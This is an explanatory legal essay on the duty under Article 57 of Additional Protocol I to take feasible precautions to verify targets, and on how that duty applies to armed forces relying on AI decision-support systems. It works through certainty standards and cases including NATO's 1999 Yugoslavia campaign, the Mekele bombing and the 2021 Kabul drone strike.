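# Feasible precautions and military decision-support AI: what deployers must check, test and report

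## What must an attacker check before a strike, and who counts as a deployer of AI?

The law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its basic rule is that they may direct attacks only against military objectives, meaning objects (and, in much of the literature, also persons) that the law allows them to attack. To apply that rule, commanders rely mostly on second-hand information, such as satellite images, intercepted calls, informants and old target lists. Some of it is wrong or out of date, so the law obliges an attacker to check a target before striking it. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift the data and propose targets, while a human makes the final decision. Lawyers disagree about what the duty to check requires of the people who rely on this software, and much of the disagreement is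 about what the word "feasible" means.

### The duties in Article 57

The main legal text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and codifies the rules on attacks. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it is neither civilian nor under special protection (as a hospital is), and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking it. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances ruling at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This duty to verify is a duty of effort, so a commander who did everything feasible has not broken it, even if the strike hit a civilian house.

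Article 57(2)(a)(ii) separately requires the same people to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and tactics (the "means and methods" of attack), so as to avoid or at least minimize incidental harm to civilians. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004) gives the example of a wire-guided anti-tank missile, which is less likely than a mortar round to cause such harm. Choosing a weapon carefully does not make up for failing to verify the target, because an accurate missile aimed at a school mistaken for a barracks will still hit the school. Verification must also come before any weighing of civilian harm against military gain. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, applies only once the target is a military objective.

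Article 57(1) is wider than either duty. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, whether or not anyone is attacking. Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that "military operations" include troop movements and other activity before combat, so the paragraph must be able to create obligations that the rules on attacks do not. Many other readers treat it as a statement of purpose with no force of its own. The wider reading matters for AI because an army may compile a database of suspected fighters months before any strike. It is not yet attacking anybody, but on Quéguiner's reading it must already take constant care in how it compiles the database.

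The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol. A US Army and Marine Corps field manual, in its chapter *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* (2019), cites the Protocol as an example of a treaty that binds American partners but not the United States. Iran is not a party either, according to a footnote in the legal journal JUSTICE. These states can still owe the duty to verify under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. Sari treats the duty as custom, based on a 2005 ICRC study. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls it only "likely" custom, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Quéguiner holds that the drafters of 1977 wrote down an existing rule, although the ICRC's own commentary on the Protocol had called it new.

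The US Department of Defense, announcing an update of its Law of War Manual, referred to "the obligation to take feasible precautions to verify" that potential targets are military objectives. Israel's Supreme Court, in a 2006 judgment that Sari discusses, required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" before an attack on a civilian said to be taking part in hostilities. These statements are good evidence that both countries accept a duty to verify targets, but weaker evidence that they accept every word of the treaty version. "Feasible precautions" could be read as requiring less than "everything feasible", and a government bound only by custom has some room to argue for that reading.

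### Four steps of verification

Article 57 does not list the checks an attacker must make. The omission was deliberate. The ICRC told the drafting conference that it had proposed flexible wording so that each armed force could work out the details itself. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that the duty still implies at least four steps.

Suppose a headquarters suspects that a vehicle under a tarpaulin in a farmyard is a mobile rocket launcher. The staff first gather information, such as drone footage, radio intercepts and reports of launches from nearby fields. They then assess how reliable it is. The footage may be two days old, and two reports that seem to confirm each other may come from the same informant. The third step is legal characterization, in which the staff decide whether the vehicle is a military objective. An enemy rocket launcher is one by its nature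 and a farmer's lorry is not, though the lorry could become one if the enemy used it to carry rockets. The last step, which Sari calls individuation, is to confirm that the vehicle the pilot is about to hit is the one the staff assessed. If the launcher left at dawn and a lorry now stands in the same yard, the pilot could hit the lorry even if the staff carried out the first three steps correctly.

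Only the third of these, legal characterization, appears expressly in the treaty. Sari infers the others, partly from the ordinary meaning of "verify" and partly from the verb's object, "the objectives to be attacked", which refers to particular things and people. A commander who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether a particular vehicle is a rocket launcher. The inference has support in practice. The US manual lists a review of the accuracy and reliability of the information first among its examples of feasible precautions, and Australian doctrine separates locating and observing a target from assessing its legal status.

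Individuation, or confirming which object is about to be struck, gets less attention than it should. Wolf observes that textbook examples usually concern whether a known object, such as a bridge, qualifies as a military objective. But NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because the attackers mistook it for a different building. Wolf argues that the duty has to cover such errors, because otherwise an attacker could study a factory carefully, order pilots to bomb from an altitude at which they cannot tell it from nearby civilian buildings, and still comply. This seems right. Quéguiner raises a related problem from Iraq in 2003, where US forces located enemy leaders by their satellite phones, although tracing a phone does not always locate its owner.

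### Planned and fast-moving targeting

In a large military organization, different people take these steps at different times. NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, provides for two procedures. In the planned one, called deliberate targeting, staff look for possible targets and compile a folder of intelligence on each, and others test the quality of that intelligence. A validation review then decides, among other things, whether each target is a lawful military objective. Commanders rank the validated targets and approve a list. Immediately before the strike, those carrying it out must positively identify the target, which means being reasonably certain that the person or object they are about to strike is the one on the list.

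Dynamic targeting is for targets that are found too late for this procedure, or that nobody expected. Staff find the target, fix its location, track it and obtain approval to engage, often within a single cell and in a short time. They apply the same legal tests, but with fewer formalities and often less detail about the target.

In either procedure, the duty continues after a list is approved. Sari notes that validation assesses the target as described in the folder, and may take place weeks before the attack. The UK manual therefore tells commanders to keep reviewing their target lists. A building may be a military objective one day because it houses an enemy headquarters, and lose that status the next because the headquarters has moved.

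### Decision-support AI and autonomous weapons

Decision-support AI informs or recommends targeting decisions that a human then makes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes systems that filter and flag information, forecast events such as troop movements, or recommend a course of action or a target. The US programme Project Maven detects and labels objects in drone video and satellite imagery for human analysts. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") reportedly cross-references phone, imagery and location data, and can check whether a flagged telephone number is at a particular address. A person or object that a system proposes as a target is called a nomination here, though NATO uses the word for a later stage, when staff put validated targets forward for attack.

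An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A fairly simple example is the Israeli-made Harpy, which flies to a set area, circles while searching for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives onto a match. The operator chooses the area and the category of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. Because such a system applies force itself, the law treats it as a weapon, subject to the rules on weapons, including legal review before a state adopts a new one.

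The two kinds of system also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. When decision-support AI makes the same mistake, Blanchard and Bruun explain, harm follows only if a human accepts the output and acts on it. The human is therefore the safeguard, and how well that safeguard works depends on whether the human is in a position to disagree. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

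The boundary between the categories is not always firm. The same American Patriot air-defence system can run in a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, or an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Practice also varies widely within decision support. In some uses, as Sari observes, the operator still has a real choice, while in others the operator may do little more than confirm the machine's proposal. Both count as decision support, so we can infer very little from the label alone about how much checking a human has done.

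### False positives and false negatives

Any method of sorting targets from civilians, human or automated, can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a civilian or civilian object wrongly classified as a target. A false negative is a real target that the method misses or wrongly rejects.

Reducing one error often increases the other. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a set threshold as a militant. The report's accuracy is disputed, and Wolf uses it only as an illustration, but software that classifies people commonly works this way. If the ratings carry any information, a higher threshold will put fewer civilians on the list but leave more militants off it. Wolf makes the general point that stricter standards of accuracy may lead attackers to miss more real targets.

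The law treats false positives and false negatives differently. On Wolf's reading, verification is meant to reduce the risk that an attacker strikes civilians by mistake, so its main concern is false positives. False negatives count as a military disadvantage, which an attacker may consider when deciding what is feasible. Choosing the threshold is therefore partly a legal decision, and it matters who makes it.

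### Who owes the duty

The treaty places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the drafting conference, Switzerland and Austria took this to mean the higher levels of command. Switzerland also entered a reservation to the paragraph but withdrew it in 2005. The prevailing view is now that the duty depends on what a person can decide, whatever their rank. The UK manual applies it to anyone with "any discretion in the way the attack is carried out", which can range from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. A speaker at the Sanremo Roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) used a similar test of authority and practical capability, and saw no reason to read a minimum level of command into the text.

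The commander who approves a strike plainly owes the duty. Quéguiner accepts that commanders cannot know every target personally, but holds them responsible if they have reliable intelligence and still decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. It is much less settled how this applies when the intelligence comes from a model and nobody has told the commander its error rate.

Analysts are a harder case, since they may never see the order to attack. The UK test covers an analyst who belongs to the planning staff and has a say in the choice of target. Quéguiner goes further and finds a level of liability at every link in the chain, so an intelligence service is liable for unreliable information it has passed on. One practical reason for this is that undue reliance on vague or incorrect analysis can give decision-makers false confidence that they have identified a target, as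 Voss (2025) warns in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*. The officer who sets the threshold on a system like Lavender probably belongs in this group too, because that setting determines whose names the analysts and the commander see.

The ministry that buys the system may do so years before any particular attack, so its procurement staff can hardly be said to "plan or decide upon" one, but the state is still bound. Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy notes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that the law primarily addresses states, and argues that investment and design choices shape later targeting decisions. Quéguiner, however, finds no obligation to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, only an obligation to make systematic use of the most effective means reasonably available. But the means available to a commander in the field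 are largely those the ministry has bought, along with whatever test results and training came with them.

Article 57 usually does not apply to the vendor. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI encourages technology companies to assess how armed forces might use their products and to avoid contributing to violations, but it frames this as advice, not as a duty to verify targets. A company engineer who sat with the planning staff and adjusted the software for a specific strike would be harder to exclude, because the discretion test does not depend on wearing a uniform. Ordinarily, though, the deployer of decision-support AI is the armed force that uses it, together with the commanders and staff who rely on it, and buying the software does not transfer their duty to the seller.

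## What have states and courts taken "feasible" to mean?

### From "shall ensure" to "everything feasible"

The word "feasible" was a compromise. In 1956 the ICRC proposed rules that would have required anyone who ordered an attack to "make sure" that the objectives were military and "duly identified". Governments did not adopt them. In 1972 the ICRC showed government experts a new draft, which also required attackers to refrain from attacking a target if they could not establish that it was military. *Precautions in Attack Under International Humanitarian Law* (Yashyna, 2018) reproduces both texts and records that some experts wanted stronger wording and others weaker. One objection, which Sari traces to a 1971 meeting, was that commanders often lack the information to be certain what a target is.

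The ICRC's next draft, in 1973, offered two wordings of the duty. Those who plan or decide upon an attack either "shall ensure" that the objectives are duly identified as military or "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it. At the diplomatic conference, the United Kingdom chose the second wording because it thought "shall ensure" implied an absolute obligation that no army could meet. Belgium made the same point using the civil-law distinction between a duty to achieve a result, such as a carrier's duty to deliver a parcel, and a duty of effort, such as a doctor's duty to give proper care. Belgium concluded that precautions in attack were a duty of effort, and the conference in effect agreed.

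The working group then replaced "reasonable" with "feasible". Its Rapporteur, whom Yashyna quotes, explained that many representatives found "reasonable" too subjective, and understood "feasible" to mean "that which is practicable, or practically possible". The committee adopted the article by 66 votes to none with 3 abstentions, and the full conference adopted it by 90 to none with 4 abstentions. Afghanistan expressed regret in writing that the text gave commanders in the field so little specific guidance.

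"Feasible" can be more demanding than "reasonable". For example, a second drone pass may be possible even though many sensible officers would not bother with it. This part of the article also omits the 1972 clause about refraining from attack, so Article 57(2)(a)(i) sets how much effort attackers must make to verify a target but not how sure they must be afterwards.

### The definition in the declarations

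When the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and other states ratified Additional Protocol I, they declared how they understood "feasible". They shared the definition given earlier, which qualifies the Rapporteur's words by the circumstances ruling at the time and by humanitarian and military considerations. States also put this definition into the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons and the 1996 protocol on mines and booby-traps. Yashyna argues that declarations of this kind interpret Article 57 without excluding or modifying any part of it, so they do not have the legal effect of reservations. If so, no state can use its declaration to opt out of the duty.

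The phrase "ruling at the time" means that commanders are not judged with hindsight. The United Kingdom made this explicit in a further declaration, which says that commanders necessarily base decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them from all sources at the relevant time. This does not excuse a commander who failed to look at available information.

The reference to "military considerations" has larger consequences, because it allows an attacker to take into account the military disadvantages of a check. Wolf points out that this is unusual. A state can argue that a particular method of verification was not feasible because it would have slowed an operation, exposed its troops or let too many real targets escape, but it cannot use such disadvantages to justify deliberately attacking civilian objects. New Zealand's military manual, which Sari cites, tells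 commanders to consider how complete and reliable their existing information is, what reconnaissance resources they have, and how much risk their force would run in gathering more information.

States have agreed on which considerations count under the definition, but not on how much weight each should get. Suppose a commander orders a strike without waiting an hour for better footage, because the aircraft would have to circle within range of enemy missiles. The commander can defend the decision by citing the risk to the crew, and a critic can use the same definition to object by citing the risk to the people in the building.

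The main statement of the American position is the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. It starts from the difficulty of establishing facts in war, when combatants have to decide while the enemy is attacking and trying to deceive them. In a passage that Schmitt and Schauss (2019) quote at length in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, the department reasons that the importance of winning often justifies acting on limited information, even where this would be unreasonable outside armed conflict. The manual's examples of feasible precautions are still fairly concrete. Attackers should review the reliability of the intelligence and confirm that the person or object in front of them is the intended target. These checks are much the same as those in the European accounts, but the department more readily accepts that they may leave a good deal unknown.

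### How certain must an attacker be?

Staff may do everything feasible and still be unsure. After watching the vehicle in the farmyard for as long as they could, they may believe it is probably a rocket launcher but possibly a lorry. Two other articles of the Protocol then determine whether they may attack. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools.

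Neither article states how much doubt is enough. Australia proposed that the presumption for persons last until the person's status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that it last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both amendments, and Schmitt and Schauss conclude that the conference left the required level of certainty unsettled. Governments and the ICRC have since used several formulas for that level, most of which Sari collects.

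| Document | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary (1987) | "even if there is only slight doubt" | Planners must call for additional information |
| UK manual | "substantial doubt" | The person gets the benefit of the doubt |
| Norwegian manual | "more likely than not" | Below this level, no attack |
| French manual | "reasonable certainty" | Required when analysing the target and again before engaging it |
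| Spanish doctrine | "reasonable certainty" | Required before an attack begins |
| US manual | Honest belief in good faith | "Mere speculation" is not enough |

These formulas do not all address the same question, so they do not form a single scale from strict to lenient. The ICRC's "slight doubt" standard obliges planners to look for more information, but its wording does not forbid an attack if some doubt remains after they have looked. Many writers reject the standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete and slight doubt is almost always present when fighters hide among civilians. That objection is strong against a rule that slight doubt bars an attack, but weaker against a rule that slight doubt requires planners to look again where feasible.

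Norway's formula is the only one that translates directly into a probability, which matters once software assigns scores to people. It is also permissive on its own. An army that attacked a hundred people, each with a 51% chance of being a lawful target, could expect 49 of them to be unlawful targets. This is hard to reconcile with a presumption that people are civilians when there is doubt. The Norwegian manual has other safeguards, including a requirement to identify a person again if the attackers lose sight of him.

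The British test leaves room for interpretation. The UK manual adds that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss infer that whether doubt is "substantial" depends partly on military factors. On their reading, a soldier facing a speeding car at a checkpoint and a planner with a month to study a house would apply the same test but reach different levels of certainty.

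It is also unclear whether a government that uses the phrase "reasonable certainty" is stating the law or setting a policy. The French wording closely follows NATO's definition of positive identification. US forces adopted a similar standard for ground combat in Afghanistan and Iraq, but Schmitt and Schauss do not accept it as evidence of what the law requires, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law for policy reasons. In 2013, for example, the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. France and Spain state their standard in documents on the law of armed conflict, which makes it somewhat better evidence of a legal view but does not show that other states must meet the standard.

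The American formula concerns the attacker's state of mind. The attacker must decide in good faith, based on the information available and in light of the circumstances. Being a male of military age is not enough on its own to make someone a target. The 2016 edition of the manual denied that the presumptions in Articles 50 and 52 were customary law, which Schmitt and Schauss, one of them a serving US Army lawyer, considered a mistake. The 2023 revision accepts a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Careless attackers can still act in good faith, so the test protects civilians only if attackers must also have made a proper effort to find out what they were attacking. The American standard of certainty therefore depends heavily on the duty to verify.

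### The NATO bombing of Yugoslavia

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks, flying 10,484 strike sorties and killing about 500 civilians. A committee then advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to open criminal investigations. Its 2000 report described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute", a phrase that is often quoted. According to the report, a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and must direct his forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. Commanders and aircrew keep some discretion over which resources to use and how. Wolf attributes this account to the tribunal itself, but the committee was only an advisory body.

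The committee also thought that a single incident was not enough to judge precautions by. If they had worked in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures did not necessarily show that they were inadequate. The committee applied this reasoning to NATO's practice of flying above 15,000 feet, out of reach of Yugoslav air defences, where pilots might not be able to verify a target with the naked eye. It found that flying at that height was not inherently unlawful, and believed that with modern technology NATO had met its obligation to distinguish in the vast majority of cases.

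The reasoning has some force, since even a good procedure sometimes fails. But a high success rate does not show whether a further check was feasible in the cases that went wrong. Many targets, such as barracks and airfields, are easy to identify, so an air force can have a high overall success rate while taking too little care over vehicles on a road.

In one of the incidents, on 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. The pilots had seen villages burning one after another and thought the vehicles belonged to the forces responsible. NATO said that the vehicles looked military to the naked eye from the attack altitude, although they looked like tractors on the cockpit video. At about 12:40 someone raised a doubt because Serb convoys were not usually so large, and an order to suspend the attacks followed at about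 13:00. The committee accepted that the aircrews "could have benefitted from lower altitude scrutiny" early on, but advised against an investigation because neither the aircrews nor their commanders had been reckless enough to sustain criminal charges.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, which killed three people, resulted from faulty data. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, for which the planners had a street address. An intelligence officer tried to locate the address using land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate position, and picked out the embassy instead. None of the three maps consulted showed the agency or the embassy's current location. Reviewers then checked the target file's coordinates against a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target, so the check was circular and could not reveal the mistake.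 Another officer suspected that the building was the wrong one, but the concern never reached anyone senior enough to stop the strike.

The committee declined to blame the aircrew, who had received the wrong target, or senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency. The United States paid compensation, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. The committee's decision is understandable as a ruling on individual guilt, but it leaves open whether the United States as a whole did everything feasible. It is hard to believe that checking a foreign embassy's location was impracticable.

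The committee recommended no investigation into any incident, but this was not a finding that NATO had complied with Article 57 throughout. The crime of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, so an attacker who, through ordinary negligence, fails to take all feasible precautions does not commit it. The evidence was also limited. The committee relied mainly on public documents, tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest, and did not speak to anyone who had directed or carried out the bombing. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms. CBS News reported that Amnesty International criticized NATO's choice of targets and methods, especially the bombing of the Serbian state broadcaster.

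### The bombing of Mekele

An arbitral commission took a stricter view four years later, in a case about state liability. On 5 June 1998, early in the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to attack the airport at Mekele, in northern Ethiopia, and its defences. The first carried no bombs and strafed the airport. The second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. The third dropped cluster bombs on a school and the surrounding neighbourhood, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia counted 53 civilians dead, 12 of them schoolchildren, and 185 wounded. Eritrea admitted that the third aircraft had hit the neighbourhood by accident, but denied that the fourth had hit it.

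In its *Partial Award* on Ethiopia's Central Front claims (2004), the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission found that the fourth aircraft had bombed the same neighbourhood an hour after the third. It relied on video, hospital records and witnesses, one of whom saw the first bombing and was injured in the second. Ethiopia argued that two identical errors were so improbable that Eritrea must have aimed at the school. The Commission acknowledged that two such errors were unlikely but was not convinced. It reasoned that Eritrea had strong reasons to use its few aircraft against the Ethiopian air force, and no reason to start a practice of bombing civilians when its enemy appeared to have the stronger air force.

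The Commission could not determine why two aircraft made the same mistake, so the award does not establish that bad programming caused the deaths. Each aircraft had a computerized aiming system that released the bombs at the right moment once the pilot had lined up the target and pressed a switch. Eritrea maintained that its crews had set the two computers for different targets. The Commission noted that the programmers and pilots were "utterly inexperienced" and accepted that both computers might have received the same inaccurate data in the confusion of the day. It also considered that the third pilot might have released too early, perhaps to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and that the fourth might have aimed at the smoke.

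The Commission took its legal standard from Article 57, treating most of the Protocol as customary law. It did not criticize Eritrea's choice of the airport as a target or its choice of weapons. It also accepted that Eritrea had to use some inexperienced pilots and ground crew because it had very few others, and said the law does not demand precautions that are "practically impossible". It still held Eritrea liable, because two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their intended targets, which it said clearly indicated "a lack of essential care".

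Eritrea's conduct afterwards also counted against it. The deputy commander of its air force questioned the third pilot, who said he had hit his target, but did not question the fourth pilot or have either computer inspected. The Commission received no evidence that Eritrea had changed its training or doctrine. Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots. Because Eritrea held all the critical information, the Commission drew adverse inferences when Eritrea did not provide it.

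The award is important for anyone who relies on aiming or targeting computers, but its reasoning is open to criticism. The Commission never named the precaution that Eritrea should have taken. It inferred carelessness largely from the bad result, which comes close to imposing the obligation of result that the drafters of Article 57 had rejected. The adverse inferences partly answer this criticism, because a state that could have explained what its crews checked, and chose not to, has weak grounds for objecting when a tribunal draws its own conclusions. It also seems right that a shortage of skilled people limits what a state can do but does not excuse it from using the people it has with care, for example by having a colleague read back the coordinates an inexperienced programmer has entered.

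Much of the contrast with the Yugoslav case arises because the committee was asked about individual crimes and the Commission about state liability. But the committee also continued to assume that NATO's public explanations were honest when NATO gave it only general answers, while the Commission counted it against Eritrea that it withheld its records. The award suggests that, at least for a state facing a claim for compensation, being able to show what it checked may matter almost as much as having checked it.

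### The Israeli targeted killings judgment

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court had to decide how sure an attacker must be about a particular person, a question neither of the other bodies had to answer. The petitioners, led by the Public Committee against Torture in Israel, challenged not a single strike but Israel's policy during the second Palestinian uprising of killing members of militant organizations in the West Bank and Gaza whom it accused of planning or carrying out attacks. The court held that the legality of such killings had to be judged case by case and that an independent investigation had to follow each attack.

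The court treated the people concerned as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. An army that wants to attack such a person therefore has to establish what he has been doing, as well as who he is. Sari quotes the court as requiring well-based information before the army puts a civilian into this category, and as describing the army's burden of proof as "heavy". The information must concern the individual's own identity and activity, so showing that people like him are usually militants would not be enough.

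The judgment is stricter in tone than the good-faith test in the US manual, but it gives no figure or defined level such as "reasonable certainty". Two commanders could agree that their burden was heavy and still disagree about whether a given file of intercepts was enough to meet it.

### Is there a fixed threshold?

Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty the law requires varies with the situation. They reject the literal reading of Articles 50 and 52, under which any doubt bars an attack, because states have never fought that way. In their example, someone digging a hole beside a road may be burying a bomb. How sure the attacker must be depends on what is at stake if the person is a fighter and what is at stake if he is not. They express such relationships in formulas but warn against using these to calculate an answer,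 leaving the judgement to the reasonable commander.

Much of the evidence supports Schmitt and Schauss's variable standard of doubt. The ICRC's own 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities tied the standard to the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a wrong decision would cause. That is very different from a standard of "slight doubt". The test in a manual on air and missile warfare is only whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back, and the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations calls the necessary level of doubt "unsettled". Sari also prefers a variable standard. Schmitt and Schauss do accept a minimum, since everyone seems to agree that speculation can never justify an attack.

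Other scholars want more structure than this, and Schmitt and Schauss discuss two who published proposals in 2012. One of them, Geoffrey Corn, agrees that context matters, but he would sort the contexts in advance and give each a standard borrowed from American law on police searches and civil proof. Enemy soldiers and equipment on a conventional battlefield would require only reasonable suspicion, roughly what police need for a brief stop. Objects that normally have a civilian use would require probable cause, as for an arrest. Civilians taking part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), and unconventional targets far from active fighting would require something close to clear and convincing proof.

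Adil Haque proposes a higher minimum. An attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence to the contrary and be reliable enough to support any belief at all. The required certainty varies only above that level. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack a suspected insurgent leader if there were no feasible way to wait and learn more. The attacker might need to be nearly certain before attacking someone who did minor administrative work for an armed group.

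Haque's minimum fits the text of the Protocol better. If a sufficiently valuable target could lower the standard to just above speculation, the presumption of civilian status would barely protect a civilian who resembled an enemy general. A purely variable standard is also hard to enforce, because after a mistaken strike the commander can nearly always say that the target would have been worth the risk had it been real. Corn's ladder addresses the enforcement problem but is somewhat artificial, since real situations do not fit neatly into four classes.

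Schmitt and Schauss have in mind a commander who weighs each target in its own circumstances, but an officer who sets a single cut-off score for a list of thousands of people has chosen a fixed threshold, whether or not the law contains one. Unless someone reviews each name, the same level of certainty will apply to a suspected leader and a suspected clerk.

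## When do shortages of time, staff or intelligence excuse a missing check?

A commander may skip a check because the only drone is watching another valley or the target is about to drive away. Such a reason can fully excuse a failure to verify the target, because feasibility depends partly on military considerations. It is less convincing when the attacker caused the shortage, for instance by ordering more strikes than the staff had time to examine. Article 57 does not expressly address that case.

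### Constraints that states accept

The New Zealand Defence Force's manual, *DM 69 (2 ed) Volume 4*, lists three constraints: scarce reconnaissance, the state of the information already held, and risk to the force. The Norwegian manual refers to available means, protecting one's own forces, and "tactical and operational considerations", a phrase that could cover many circumstances. Sari cites the British manual alongside these two for similar constraints, including competing demands on scarce surveillance aircraft.

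A shortage of equipment is the simplest case. A headquarters with one drone and two suspected rocket launchers cannot watch both, and the commander may decide for military reasons which one to watch. The shortage explains why nobody watched the second vehicle, but it does not make that vehicle any more likely to be a launcher.

The information a commander already holds can increase or reduce the effort that the law requires. Another reconnaissance flight may add little if the target folder contains recent reports from several independent sources, but the commander has more reason to look again if it contains only one old photograph.

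Risk to the force is a strong reason for not sending a patrol to inspect a farmyard, or for not flying low over air defences. It does not excuse skipping checks that staff can make at a desk, such as comparing coordinates with a current map. Several of the failures behind the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade could have been caught at a desk, with no extra risk to any crew.

The New Zealand manual's list on verification omits urgency, although the manual mentions lack of time as a reason for not warning civilians before an attack. Urgency must still count, because the accepted definition of "feasible" refers to the circumstances ruling at the time. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Loren Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, also includes urgency among the factors that decision-makers weigh in practice.

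A shortage of time, staff or intelligence does not automatically permit an attack. The New Zealand Defence Force adds that such constraints give commanders no licence to disregard the prospect of civilian casualties, and that without adequate verification a commander may have to cancel or suspend the attack. Even when no further check is possible, it can still be wrong to strike, because the rules on doubt apply to whatever remains uncertain. *Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019) notes that in the 1991 Gulf War, aircrews who could not be sufficiently sure of their targets sometimes flew home with all their bombs.

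### Fixed sites and fleeting targets

How much time an attacker has depends first on whether the target can move. NATO's attacks on two Serbian bridges in 1999, which Marchant examines in detail, show how weak a claim of urgency can be when the target is fixed in place.

On 12 April, a NATO aircraft fired at a railway bridge near Grdelica. A train moved onto the bridge as the first weapon approached, and the weapon hit it. The aircraft then circled and fired at the other end of the bridge, hitting the train again. At least ten people died. The crew may have had no time to divert the first weapon, but they could have delayed the second, because the bridge would still have been there an hour later. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal was divided over whether the crew had been reckless. Marchant concludes that the crew should have suspended the attack.

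The planners had more time than the crew, and they had chosen to attack in the middle of the day. Seven weeks later, at about one o'clock on Sunday 30 May, NATO aircraft again attacked in the middle of the day, bombing a road bridge at Varvarin. It was market day and a religious feast, and by one estimate 2,000 people were nearby. Eleven civilians died. General Wesley Clark, who commanded the campaign, later wrote that it was "a good question" why NATO had not attacked at night, and that NATO then moved its attacks on bridges to night-time. The change is fairly good evidence that night attacks had been practicable all along.

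The timing of an attack is part of the choice of means and methods, which falls under a different paragraph from the duty to verify. But the Varvarin bombing also raised a question of verification. Critics said the bridge was too narrow for large military vehicles, and Human Rights Watch described it as a local crossing on a secondary road. If NATO was bombing it as a supply route, the staff needed to know what the bridge could carry, and they could have worked that out at any point in the campaign.

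Some fixed targets become urgent. A bridge that an armoured column will cross in twenty minutes will be worth much less to the attacker in an hour, as will a house that an enemy commander is about to leave. Urgency depends on how quickly the military advantage will disappear, and whether the target can move is only a rough guide to that. Where nothing will be lost by waiting, "there can be little excuse for not taking the time to plan adequately", according to US military planning doctrine quoted in *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023).

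When a target is fleeting, nobody may have had time to complete the missing check. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. The head of US Central Command explained that his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to develop a pattern of life, a picture of who comes and goes around a place and when. As Stewart and Hinds point out, observers cannot build such a picture faster than the activity itself unfolds. Older footage would not have helped much, since the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people across the city were behaving.

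If the Americans had been right about the threat, waiting might have led to deaths. This is the best argument for accepting urgency as an excuse, and it has some merit. But although urgency gives an attacker a reason to act on weak evidence, it doesn't make the evidence stronger. Whether urgency excuses a missing check should therefore depend on how serious and imminent the expected harm is. Urgency is a much weaker excuse when the target is a suspected courier who may be hard to find again than when it is a suspected bomb on its way to a crowd.

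### Shortages that the attacker created

Suppose a headquarters has ten analysts who each work twelve hours a day, for a total of 120 hours. If the commander wants 60 targets a day, they can spend two hours on each, and if he wants 120, they can spend one. If the ministry then removes half the analysts and he still wants 120, they have thirty minutes per target. An analyst who misses something in those thirty minutes really was short of time, but the commander and the ministry caused the shortage, not the enemy.

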